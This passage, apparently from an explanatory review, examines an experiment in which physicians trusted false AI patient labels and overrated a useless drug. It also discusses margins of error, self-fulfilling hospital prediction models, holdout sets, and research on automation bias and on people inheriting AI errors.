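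Physicians could barely compare recovery between treated and untreated high-label patients. The average physician left three high-label patients untreated and would have seen one recovery or none among them. Some physicians probably treated all 30 high-label patients and so had no untreated ones for comparison.

In Experiment 2, simply comparing recoveries in the two groups gives the right answer, because 21 of 30 patients recovered in each, however the physician treated them. Counting only the patients who recovered after a dose could make the drug look twice as effective in the high-label group, where there were about 16, compared with 8 in the low-label group. But the high-label group also received about twice as many doses, and about 7 of its treated patients stayed ill, compared with 3 in the low-label group. The most useful evidence was that about 13 of the 19 low-label patients who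 didn't get the drug recovered anyway.

### How much 60 patients can prove

Even a physician with perfect records would have had to allow for luck, because seven recoveries in ten patients could easily have been five or nine. The standard way to measure this starts with the variance of a recovery rate, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of patients. The variance of the difference between two rates is the sum of their variances. The margins of error that follow are calculated from the expected counts and do not come from the article.

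Take the useless drug first. Across both labels, the average physician in Experiment 2 treated 34.5 patients and left 25.5 untreated, with a recovery rate of 0.7 in each group. The variance of the difference is

0.21/34.5 + 0.21/25.5 = 0.0061 + 0.0082 = 0.0143

The square root of the variance is the standard error, 0.12, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.23. A physician who saw equal recovery rates could therefore conclude that the drug's true contingency was between −0.23 and 0.23. That range includes a drug that helped one patient in five, but the physicians' average ratings (contingencies of 0.68 and 0.47) are above it.

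Checking the labels is harder. The physician has to work out the drug's effect in high-label patients, work it out again in low-label patients, and subtract one from the other. That involves four recovery rates, each from a smaller group, and all four variances count:

0.21/23.5 + 0.21/6.5 + 0.21/11.0 + 0.21/19.0 = 0.0713

The standard error is now 0.27 and the margin is 0.52. In Experiment 1 the same calculation gives a margin of 0.56, and the three untreated high-label patients account for about three fifths of the variance. The formula is only approximate with so few patients. Physicians who treated the two groups more unevenly than average had even wider margins.

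A physician in Experiment 1 could not rule out that the drug raised recovery by 60 percentage points in high-label patients and by 40 in low-label patients. Physicians in both experiments reported about the same 20-point gap. Chance cannot explain why they rated the drug higher for high-label patients on average, because it would have pushed some physicians' ratings towards the label and others' away from it. But an individual physician's rating could be 20 points higher for high-label patients and still be consistent with the recovery data.

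A quicker check was to look only at treated patients and see whether those with the high label recovered more often. This shrinks the margin to 0.28 in Experiment 1 and 0.33 in Experiment 2, which is still too wide to exclude a gap of 20 points. The check also assumes that the two groups would have recovered equally often without the drug.

The physicians made lopsided choices about whom to treat, and they also saw too few patients. Even if they had treated exactly half of each group, the margin of error for the difference between labels would have been about 0.45. Reducing it to 0.2 would have taken roughly 300 patients, five times as many as each physician saw.

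Vinas and colleagues describe the physicians in Experiment 2 as making two mistakes, believing the classification and believing in the drug, although the information they needed was available. This criticism is fair for the drug but much weaker for the classification, because the recovery data showed no sign of a difference between the groups but could not rule out a modest one.

*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, which describes the task in its earlier form, reports that the researchers programmed the outcomes to stay close to the set rates, and that the contingencies participants met differed little from the intended ones. If the version for physicians worked the same way, the recoveries they saw stayed closer to the set rates than they would have by chance. The physicians could not have known this, so a careful one would have allowed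 for as much luck as with real patients, as the margins above do.

### A better test, and what it costs

Because physicians trusted the labels, low-label patients in Experiment 1 received about ten fewer doses than high-label patients. Each dose raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about 5 more in every 30 low-label patients would have recovered if the physician had treated both groups alike. Vinas and colleagues describe this as potential discrimination against the group. In Experiment 2 the drug did nothing, so no patient missed a recovery, but the average physician gave out about 35 useless doses. The researchers warn that with real patients, such a drug might take the place of one that works.

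A physician could have learned more by giving the drug to every second patient with each label among the first 20. In Experiment 1, about 7 of the 10 treated patients would have recovered, compared with 2 of the 10 untreated ones. That is reasonable evidence that the drug works, and the physician could then have treated the remaining 40 patients whatever their label. About 37 of the 60 patients would have recovered, 5 fewer than if the physician had treated everyone from the start. But only about 34 of the average physician's patients recovered in the experiment, because the physician left 16 or 17 untreated, most of them low-label.

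In Experiment 2, the same test would show about 7 recoveries in each group of 10. The margin after 20 patients is still 0.4, so the physician would need to continue, which could be done without harming the patients. The test reveals little about the labels early on, when each of the four groups has only about five patients, but it does stop the physician from creating a false difference between them.

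In real care, the 10 untreated patients would be people who might have recovered. Doctors normally accept that risk only in a clinical trial, with the patients' consent and when there is uncertainty about which treatment is best, which ethicists call clinical equipoise. The imaginary drug met the second condition because the instructions described it as unproven. A hospital doctor who suspected that an AI had wrongly labelled some patients as poor candidates for an established treatment would have less freedom to experiment. Withholding the treatment from patients labelled as good candidates, just to see what happened, would be hard to defend. Offering it to the supposedly poor candidates is easier to justify if the treatment is safe and plentiful, and it would produce evidence that the average physician in these experiments had too little of when judging the low-label group.

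### Forecasts that change the treatment

If the physicians in Experiment 1 had followed the labels completely, they would have treated all the high-label patients and none of the low-label ones. Then 70% of the high-label patients would have recovered, compared with 20% of the low-label patients, and the labels would have looked excellent. The physicians could not have discovered from these data that the labels were wrong, because they would have had no untreated high-label patients or treated low-label patients for comparison.

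Hospitals face a version of this problem with software that predicts patient outcomes. The prediction influences the treatment, the treatment influences the outcome, and the outcome then seems to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics. In its main example, which is hypothetical but medically realistic, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats patients who benefit little and turns away those who would have benefited more. The patients it turns away die sooner,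 as predicted, and the model separates long survivors from short survivors even better than before.

Researchers usually measure that separation with the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The labels in Experiment 1 contained no information about the patients, but their AUC for predicting recovery still depended on whom the physicians treated. It would have been 0.5 if the physicians had treated everyone, is about 0.59 given the average physician's choices, and would have reached 0.75 if they had always followed the labels.

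Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that a model can be both. In one of their cases, doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good forecast. Nothing has changed for the patients who still get treatment, so a rise in AUC, which looks like an improvement in the model, can only mean that the others are doing worse. Their simulations produced such cases without assuming unusually strong treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

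The reverse also happens. A model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, may prompt doctors to give fluids and drugs in time. If the treatment prevents the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models linked to the most successful treatments may therefore appear the least accurate. A hospital that judged models on accuracy might switch off one that was saving lives.

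Another common check is calibration, which tests whether, say, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not improved their decisions. Either it left treatment unchanged, or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody, and the researchers leave more complicated policies to later work.

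Updating a model with recent data can make it worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a 9% chance of survival to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, its forecast for the next such patient falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but nobody would find out. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback loops, notes that their effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

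These examples are invented. Direct evidence from real care is hard to get because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the other decision, which is also why the problem exists. The closest substitute is a study of doctors' forecasts rather than an AI's. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 people who were comatose after their hearts had stopped and restarted. Of these, 1,431 died either after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, where doctors may have limited treatment. The researchers showed each of these cases to three or four specialists from a panel of 38 and asked how likely the patient would have been to wake and leave hospital if full treatment had continued.

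In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 227 (16%) all of them did. This undermines the usual research practice of counting all these deaths as proof that the patient could not have recovered. But a 1% chance is very small, and all the specialists put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases. The results also rest on opinions, which often conflicted, so they do not show that doctors routinely let patients die who would have lived.

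The missing evidence sometimes emerges by accident. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions about severe brain injuries, mentions patients who survived and recovered well after their doctors delayed withdrawing life support so that their organs could be donated. The review also cites the Neurocritical Care Society's advice to wait at least 72 hours before deciding, because early forecasts are so uncertain.

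A prediction can interfere with learning even when it doesn't change any patient's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. Similarly, the labels in Experiment 1 changed how many patients recovered, while those in Experiment 2 changed only how many of the recoveries followed a dose, which still made the evidence harder to interpret.

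### Testing a forecast in a hospital

Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test of a prediction model. In such a trial, researchers randomly choose which doctors, wards or hospitals will use the model, then compare patients' outcomes between the groups. This measures whether using the model helps patients, which its accuracy cannot show. These trials are expensive and can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

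A hospital that already uses a model can instead keep a "holdout set", a random sample of patients for whom it calculates no score. Their doctors treat them as they would have without the model, so the hospital can safely use their outcomes to update it. This is gentler than leaving patients untreated, because they can still receive any treatment. The difficulty is holding out enough patients to make the updated model accurate without denying too many people the benefit of a score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout set need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total cost is four times as high, so the cost per patient falls by half.

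One example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use a score from early pregnancy to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If developers refitted the score to all recent pregnancies, it would underestimate the risk for the women most in danger, because many of them had taken aspirin. Developers can avoid this error by using a holdout set, a group of women whose doctors don't see the score. But these women face a somewhat higher risk of pre-eclampsia, since their doctors have less information when prescribing.

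Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers seldom resemble everyone else, and a model trained on them would serve other patients badly. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that holding patients out at random without their consent may be acceptable when the harm is likely to be small and slow to appear. Their example is a Scottish model that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors treat its estimate as one consideration among many. They reject random hold-outs for a widely used American model that checks hospital patients for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could kill someone within hours. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test is often hardest to justify for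 the models that most need it, because when it is more dangerous for a patient to go without a score, it is generally also more dangerous to receive a wrong one.

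## Bias or reasonable deference

Sixty patients were enough to show that the useless drug was not highly effective, but too few to show that the AI's labels were wrong. This matters for the main dispute about the study, which is whether the physicians were biased or sensibly deferred to a system they had no reason to doubt.

Vinas and colleagues lean towards bias as the explanation. They propose that automation bias leads physicians to accept the label, confirmation bias leads them to favour high-label patients when giving the drug, and the recoveries that follow produce a causal illusion. Psychologists have tested some of these steps separately on lay people.

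### From a belief to lopsided treatment

A single sentence can start the process. In *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, Yarritu and Matute (2015) asked 51 internet users to treat 100 fictitious patients with a useless drug. Eighty per cent of the patients recovered with or without it. Half the participants read that eight of the first ten patients who took the drug had recovered, and the other half read that eight of ten who had not taken it had recovered. Both sentences accurately described what the participants were about to see.

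Participants who had read about treated patients gave the drug to 74% of their own patients and rated it at 65 out of 100. Those who had read about untreated patients gave it to 45% and rated it at 45. The physicians' figures in Experiment 2 were similar, at 78% and 37% for treatment and 68 and 47 for the ratings. The studies differ in several ways, so the match may be partly luck, but this pattern can arise without an AI or a patient label.

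Once Yarritu and Matute allowed for how often each participant had given the drug, the 20-point gap in ratings shrank to about half a point. This suggests the sentence affected the ratings only by changing how often people gave the drug. But the participants had chosen how often to give it, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 114 people who only watched. For some groups the program gave the drug to 80% of patients, and for others 50%. Each participant read one of the same two sentences. People who saw the drug given more often rated it higher, while the sentence made no significant difference. These results suggest that a belief distorts which evidence people collect but has little effect on how they interpret it.

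That conclusion may not extend to the physicians. The groups in the second experiment had only 26 to 32 people each, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Participants also read their sentence only once, whereas the physicians saw a label on every patient. Yarritu and Matute discuss experiments by Fugelsang and Thompson in which people relied less on the data when the proposed cause seemed implausible. A physician who reads "lowly sensitive" may find it implausible that the drug helped this patient and therefore discount a recovery. The group's 2025 study of lay people also found signs that labels can affect ratings directly.

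To explain why a physician would accept the label in the first place, Vinas and colleagues rely on earlier research on automation bias, including a 2012 systematic review. They also cite Bowker and Star's book *Sorting Things Out* for the idea that classification systems influence people, often without their noticing. That idea would apply equally to labels assigned by a person.

### From frequent doses to a causal illusion

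Psychologists have better evidence for the last step. In an experiment described in a review by Matute and colleagues, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2013) independently varied how often a supposed cause was present and how often the outcome occurred, setting each at 80% or 20% of the time. The supposed cause never affected the outcome, but people believed most strongly that it did when both were frequent.

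Another experiment in the review changed how often participants gave patients a drug without changing what the participants had heard about its benefits. The drug was useless, but half the participants saw it cause side effects every time they gave it. Those participants gave it less often and were less convinced that it worked. Matute and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people use a treatment more because it seems effective, and it seems more effective because they use it more.

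Much of this evidence comes from Matute's group, but other researchers have studied the same effects. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024) report three experiments with a medical treatment in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*. They note that psychologists have studied the effect of frequent outcomes more often than that of frequent causes, and have seldom examined the two together.

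The physicians in Experiment 2 gave low-label patients about half as many doses as high-label ones, and the chain correctly predicts a lower rating for that group.

### The case for deference

Doctors have good reasons to follow a classification they did not make. Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians learn to work within established systems and protocols, and to challenge them only with a strong reason. Specialists design and test these systems rigorously, while a single doctor has much less information. A doctor who abandoned a sound protocol because several patients in a row did badly by chance would do harm.

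The physicians in the experiments had no patient histories or knowledge of the disease to check the AI's label against, and they could reasonably assume that somebody had tested the AI.

A rough calculation shows how far such a physician should have changed their mind. Suppose the physician starts out 90% sure that the labels are informative, in the sense that the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points more in high-label patients. The other possibility is that the labels mean nothing. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicts the data:

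new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if the labels are informative ÷ probability of the data if they mean nothing)

An average physician in Experiment 2 would have seen no difference in the drug's effect between the groups. That result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the labels are meaningless as if they are valid, given the margins of error for 60 patients. The odds that the labels are valid therefore fall from 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1, and the physician should still be 87% sure of them.

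Suppose the same physician also starts out 90% sure that the drug raises recovery by 50 percentage points, and the alternative is that it does nothing. Equal recovery rates with and without the drug are thousands of times more likely if it does nothing than if it has that effect. After seeing equal rates, the physician should be well under 1% sure that the drug works.

The starting figures are assumptions, and a physician who expected the labels to mark a much bigger difference should have lost more confidence in them. If the expected gap is 50 points instead of 20, the physician's belief in the labels falls to about 60%. But the contrast between the two beliefs holds for any reasonable figures. A careful physician could have finished the experiment still trusting the labels but no longer believing the drug was powerful.

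Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that, given this argument, their findings "cannot completely distinguish between cognitive bias and adaptive behavior". They reply that the labels affected the physicians' beliefs as well as their actions. A doctor can follow a protocol out of caution while noticing that it does not seem to work. When the researchers asked how effective the drug had been, the physicians no longer had a patient to protect and should have based their answers on the recoveries.

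The reply is convincing about the drug but less convincing about the labels. A reasonable belief combines prior knowledge with new evidence. If the physicians had good reason to trust the labels at the start, and the recoveries gave little evidence of whether the labels were correct, that trust should also have shaped their final ratings.

### How well each account explains the two errors

Deference explains well why physicians believed the labels. They rated the drug higher for high-label patients in both experiments, and 60 outcomes did not change their minds. The chain of biases also explains this mistaken belief, through the lopsided doses, so the ratings alone are not enough to determine which account is right.

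But deference does not fully explain the treatment choices. The physicians had no cost or side effects to weigh, so even one who trusted the AI completely should have treated everyone if they wanted patients to recover. Yet physicians in both experiments often withheld the drug from low-label patients. They may have had sensible reasons beyond trust in the label, such as assuming that an unproven drug carries risks, as it would in a hospital, or wanting a few untreated patients for comparison.

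The study found no link between physicians' trust in the AI and their treatment choices. This counts slightly against reasonable deference, since a physician who deferred for good reasons should have stopped using the labels after deciding that the AI was unreliable. The evidence is weak because a physician who lost trust in the AI only near the end would already have treated most of the patients.

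The belief in the useless drug is much harder to explain as deference, because nobody had vouched for the drug. The labels' wording hinted that it did something, which might justify some initial optimism, but not an average rating of 68 after about 18 of 25 untreated patients had recovered. A causal illusion explains this error better, and the one-sided rating scale explains some of it.

Both accounts can also be true of the same physician. Yarritu and Matute's participants read an accurate sentence and acted on it reasonably, yet many came to believe that a useless drug worked. A physician could likewise have good reason to accept the label, treat patients accordingly, and then mistake the run of recoveries that followed for proof that the drug worked.

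### Whether a causal illusion is really an error

Like most researchers in this field, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019) take contingency as the correct answer in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, so they count any rating above zero for a useless drug as a mistake. Others think people may be making a sensible inference from limited information, and some of the best evidence for that view comes from two of the physician study's authors.

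In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, Blanco and Matute begin with an example in which three in ten patients recover after taking a drug. The drug looks useless if the disease is flu, because most people recover from flu anyway, but the same result looks impressive if the disease is cancer. Readers don't know how many patients recover without the drug, so they estimate this from what they know about the disease.

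The researchers tested this with a story about alien eggs, so that participants would have no relevant experience. Participants could spray each egg with a chemical that supposedly caused a mutation but did nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of the eggs mutated. Participants who had first seen 20 unsprayed eggs, 14 of which mutated, rated the chemical's effect at 33 out of 100, while the others rated it at 51. In the second experiment, 30% of the eggs mutated. Participants who had first learned that mutations were rare rated the effect at 32, while the others rated it at 24.

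Blanco and Matute tried several explanations and found that only one fitted both results. It comes from an analysis by McKenzie and Mikkelsen, who worked out how much each kind of case should count for someone who expects the cause and the outcome to be rare. To illustrate, suppose that 10% of patients take a drug and 10% recover. The doctor wants to know whether the drug is useless or whether half of those who take it recover:

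| Patient | Share of patients if the drug is useless | Share if it works | How much the odds that it works are multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Treated, stayed ill | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Untreated, recovered | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Untreated, stayed ill | 81% | 85% | 1.05 |

A treated patient who recovers is by far the most informative case, and an untreated patient who stays ill gives the doctor almost no information. Participants in these experiments usually pay special attention to recoveries after a dose, which is therefore good reasoning if treatment and recovery are both rare. If 90% of patients took the drug and 90% recovered, the first and last figures in the final column would swap, and a treated recovery would provide almost no information.

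The physicians' first impressions may have been reasonable. They had read that the disease was rare, and they had no information about how many patients recover without treatment. Someone who expected few to recover would be impressed when the first few treated patients got better. But by the end of Experiment 2, about 42 of 60 patients had recovered, many of them without the drug. A physician who updated sensibly would have stopped treating recoveries as rare.

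The egg experiments also produced a result that is hard to reconcile with sensible inference. The researchers asked participants to imagine 100 new eggs and estimate how many would mutate with the chemical and how many without it. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no eggs beforehand estimated that 52 would mutate with the chemical and 60 without it. These estimates imply that the chemical slightly prevented mutations, yet the same participants had rated it moderately effective at causing them. They gave the estimates after the ratings, and this order may have affected their answers. The researchers also asked participants directly which kinds of case counted as evidence and which as coincidence, but the answers were inconclusive.

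A different defence is that people simply need more data. Matute and colleagues ran a computer simulation with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of learning by association. The model gives a strength to the drug and another to the background, meaning everything else that might produce a recovery. After each patient it adjusts the strengths of whatever was present in proportion to its prediction error:

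change in strength = learning rate × (what happened − what the model predicted)

When a treated patient recovers, the drug and the background share the credit. When an untreated patient recovers, only the background gets credit, so less of the credit for later recoveries goes to the drug. If most patients get the drug, the background gains credit slowly and the drug keeps undeserved credit for longer. The illusion eventually faded in the simulation, but it took longest when treatment and recovery were both frequent.

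People seem to improve less than the model. Barberia and colleagues gave participants much longer training, which according to Ng and colleagues weakened the illusion but did not remove it. Ng and colleagues' own experiments, with a light and an unrelated electric shock, suggest that too little data is only part of the problem. When the light was on three times as often as it was off, participants estimated that shocks came 45% of the time without it, but the true figure was 75%. When the light was on half the time, they estimated 47%, close to the true 50%, but the illusion remained.

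Contingency may also not be the right standard, since people can reasonably judge a drug by the proportion of symptoms it removes, as participants in *When Success Is Not Enough* seemed to do. But that reasoning does not justify judging a drug effective when it changes nothing.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Vinas and colleagues suggest telling physicians whether the AI is validated or still experimental. Researchers could also state its accuracy, for example 95%, 75% or 50%, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Physicians who defer for good reasons should follow the labels less as the stated accuracy falls, and ignore them at 50%. If physicians still followed the labels at 50%, automation bias would be the better explanation. If the belief in the useless drug comes from frequent doses and recoveries, it should persist at all three accuracy levels.

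This would test why physicians accept a label, but not what keeps them believing it. Physicians who distrust the AI from the start will treat the two groups more evenly, so both accounts predict a smaller gap in their ratings. To separate the accounts, researchers could borrow the method of Yarritu and Matute's second experiment and have the program assign the drug to 15 of the 30 patients in each group. If physicians still rated the drug higher for high-label patients, they would be relying on the label itself. If the gap disappeared, it must have come from treating one group more often than the other.

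Vinas and colleagues also want to know whether physicians with research training do better. The title of one recent study, *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, gives some reason to expect that they do. Even if they do, that would not settle the dispute, because research training might make doctors better at comparing recovery rates, less willing to defer, or both.

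Changing the physicians' goal would be more informative. In earlier work that Matute and colleagues review, people trying to produce an outcome often overestimated their influence on it. People told to find out whether they had any influence, and to act about half the time, judged it accurately. If physicians given those instructions recognised that the drug was useless, then the original group could have done so too, but had been trying to heal patients instead of testing the treatment.

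The clearest test of bias versus deference might be to tell physicians, after the last patient but before the ratings, that the labels were random. A physician who was only deferring to the AI would then have no reason to rate the drug differently for the two groups. But a physician who had given high-label patients twice as many doses, and seen twice as many of them recover afterwards, might still feel that the drug had worked better for that group.

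## Earlier experiments with people who were not physicians

Before recruiting any physicians, Vinas, Blanco and Matute gave 269 lay people the same 60-patient task with equally false labels, but did not tell them that an AI had sorted the patients. These participants still rated the drug as more effective for patients with the high label, so the effect can occur without physicians or any mention of AI.

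### The 2025 study of labels and budgets

*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, published in *Scientific Reports* in May 2025, examined what happens when a shortage coincides with a wrong classification. The question came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when health systems reserved scarce treatments for the patients they expected to benefit most, and some nursing-home residents in Spain did not receive them.

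Limited resources can improve people's judgment when patients are not labeled. In *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025), participants with a tight budget gave a useless drug to fewer patients than participants with plenty of money did, and were less convinced that it worked. Treating fewer patients gave them more chances to see patients recover without the drug. The researchers suspected that labels would spoil this advantage, because people would save money by withholding the drug from only one group.

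The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, 99 internet users could give patients a drug that worked. In the second, 170 psychology students could give a useless one, with the same recovery rates that the physicians later saw. Each participant randomly received a scarce or an abundant budget, shown as a bar on the screen. Each dose used a sixtieth of the scarce budget or a six-hundredth of the abundant one, so even the scarce budget covered all 60 patients. It felt scarce because the instructions warned that money usually ran out and the bar turned orange and then red.

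The researchers expected people with an abundant budget to treat everyone alike and so discover that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, these participants did treat the two groups at similar rates, so they must have seen about as many recoveries under one label as under the other. Yet they still rated the drug as more effective for high-label patients. Unequal treatment rates, the usual explanation for such a gap, can hardly account for this one. The researchers called the result surprising and concluded that participants had trusted the classification over their own experience.

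As predicted, participants with a scarce budget gave high-label patients about as many doses as the other participants did, but they gave low-label patients fewer and rated them lower. With the useless drug, participants on both budgets favoured high-label patients, and the scarce budget again widened the gap in both treatment and ratings.

To find out why the budget changed the ratings for low-label patients, the researchers used a mediation analysis. This splits an effect into a part that runs through an intermediate step, here the number of doses, and a direct remainder. For the useless drug, in standardised units, the result was

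0.333 (total) = 0.207 (through doses) + 0.126 (direct)

The doses accounted for about 62% of the budget's effect. The researchers call this total mediation because the budget's direct effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.070), but that effect may not be zero. Participants also chose their own doses, so random assignment supports a causal conclusion only about the budget's total effect.

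For the working drug, the printed indirect effect (0.682) and direct effect (0.060) do not add up to the printed total (−0.393). If the total and the direct effect are right, the indirect effect through doses should be −0.453, and 0.682 may be the strength of the link between doses and ratings alone. In that case, the doses would still explain the whole effect.

### Whether physicians behaved like everyone else

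In the 2026 article, Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians are as inclined as anyone else to follow an AI. They tested no lay people in that study, so the conclusion depends on a comparison with the 2025 study.

The 2025 article shows its averages only in graphs, but the size of each gap between labels can be calculated from its test statistics. Dividing a t-value by the square root of the number of participants gives d, the measure of effect size that the 2026 article uses for physicians. For example, when lay people had a scarce budget and a working drug, the gap in treatment rates was d = 12.81/√47 = 1.87.

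| Gap between labels (d) | Lay people, scarce budget | Lay people, abundant budget | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: treatment rate | 1.87 | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| Working drug: effectiveness judgment | 1.45 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Useless drug: treatment rate | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Useless drug: effectiveness judgment | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The figures for lay people are approximate because the tests behind them pool the variation of both budget groups. Every gap in the table favours high-label patients, which loosely supports the claim, in that physicians made the same kind of mistake as lay people.

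The claim that physicians and lay people behaved alike is weaker for treatment decisions. The 2026 article describes no budget limit, so the closest match for the physicians is the lay group with an abundant budget. With a working drug, that group treated high-label and low-label patients at similar rates, while the physicians clearly favoured high-label patients. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.29 and 0.91. If anything, the physicians relied on the label more than comparable lay people did when deciding whom to treat. With the useless drug, the two samples were closer, and chance could explain the difference.

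Vinas and colleagues say they changed the earlier procedure in two ways, by recruiting physicians and attributing the labels to an AI. But the 2026 article also does not mention the budget or the instruction to heal as many patients as possible. The lay participants had read that there was usually a surplus of money, so for them that instruction was close to an invitation to treat everyone. Without such encouragement, the physicians may have been warier of an unproven drug.

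The labels for the less promising patients also differed. They were "barely sensitive" in the first lay experiment, "non-sensitive" in the second and "lowly sensitive" for the physicians. Withholding a drug makes more sense when it supposedly cannot help a patient than when it might help a little. The lay participants were also younger, with mean ages of 28 and 19, compared with 39 and 37 for the physicians, and the students took part for course credit.

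Any of these differences could have shifted the results. The 2025 article warns against comparing even its own two experiments, because they differed in sample, language and labels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. To find out whether physicians resist a wrong label better or worse than lay people, researchers would need to give both groups the same version of the task.

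When the drug worked, the gap in ratings was 0.71 among lay people with an abundant budget, who had heard nothing about an AI, and 0.70 among physicians, who had heard about one. Stating that some patients are more sensitive than others seems to be enough to shape people's ratings, whoever makes the statement. The AI may still have made a difference, since its authority could have strengthened the effect while medical training weakened it by about as much.

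### Repeating an AI's errors after it is gone

Matute's group had earlier tested people who could check an AI's advice visually. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed participants pictures of fictitious tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive for the disease if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half, if it had more light cells than dark ones.

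Some participants saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI above each picture. The diagnosis was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. These ten were harder than most, but people without the AI rarely got them wrong. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the assisted group misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten, compared with 0.7 for the unassisted group.

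Two online experiments, with 199 and 197 people, then tested what happened once the AI was switched off. The table gives the error rates for the kind of sample that the AI always misclassified.

| Order of the two phases | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then without | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: without AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
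| Experiment 3: without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes when they worked without it. They may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. Vicente and Matute find some support for the second explanation in five new samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so had no correct answer. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

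The last row of the table contradicts the researchers' prediction that people who first practised alone would be better protected against the AI's errors. These participants had shown that they could do the task, with an error rate of 7%, but that rate rose to 37% as soon as the AI appeared.

Knowing that the AI was fallible was also not enough to stop participants from following its incorrect advice. In Experiment 3, 81% of participants reported noticing mistakes in the advice, whereas the physicians rated their AI as fairly reliable after 60 patients. Errors were also much harder for the physicians to detect, because they had to compare recovery rates across many patients, while the tissue participants could see each error in a single picture. However, following the tissue AI usually led to the right answer, while following the labels given to the physicians never helped.

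Trust in the AI was not consistently linked to repeating its errors, and it did not predict whom the physicians treated. In the first two tissue experiments, people who repeated more of the AI's errors also rated it as more helpful and accurate, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64. In the third, the correlations were close to zero. Participants rated the AI at the end, so following it may have raised their opinion of it rather than the reverse.

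Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their second phase took place in the same session as the first. The experiments do not show whether the errors would have lasted until the next day.

Later studies found the effect again. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical training, found that participants who had learned with a biased AI kept making more of the same kind of error as the AI when they worked alone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same trainees were slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right, so they had also picked up some good habits from it.

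*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment that repeated the test with 243 people, including a control group that never saw AI advice. On the samples that the AI misclassified, participants who used the AI without a prior warning were wrong 35% of the time with its advice and 24% of the time after the advice was removed. The corresponding error rates in the control group were 4% and 6%.

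Matute was a researcher on all these tissue experiments, but work from outside her group also supports their findings. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves across several kinds of task.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

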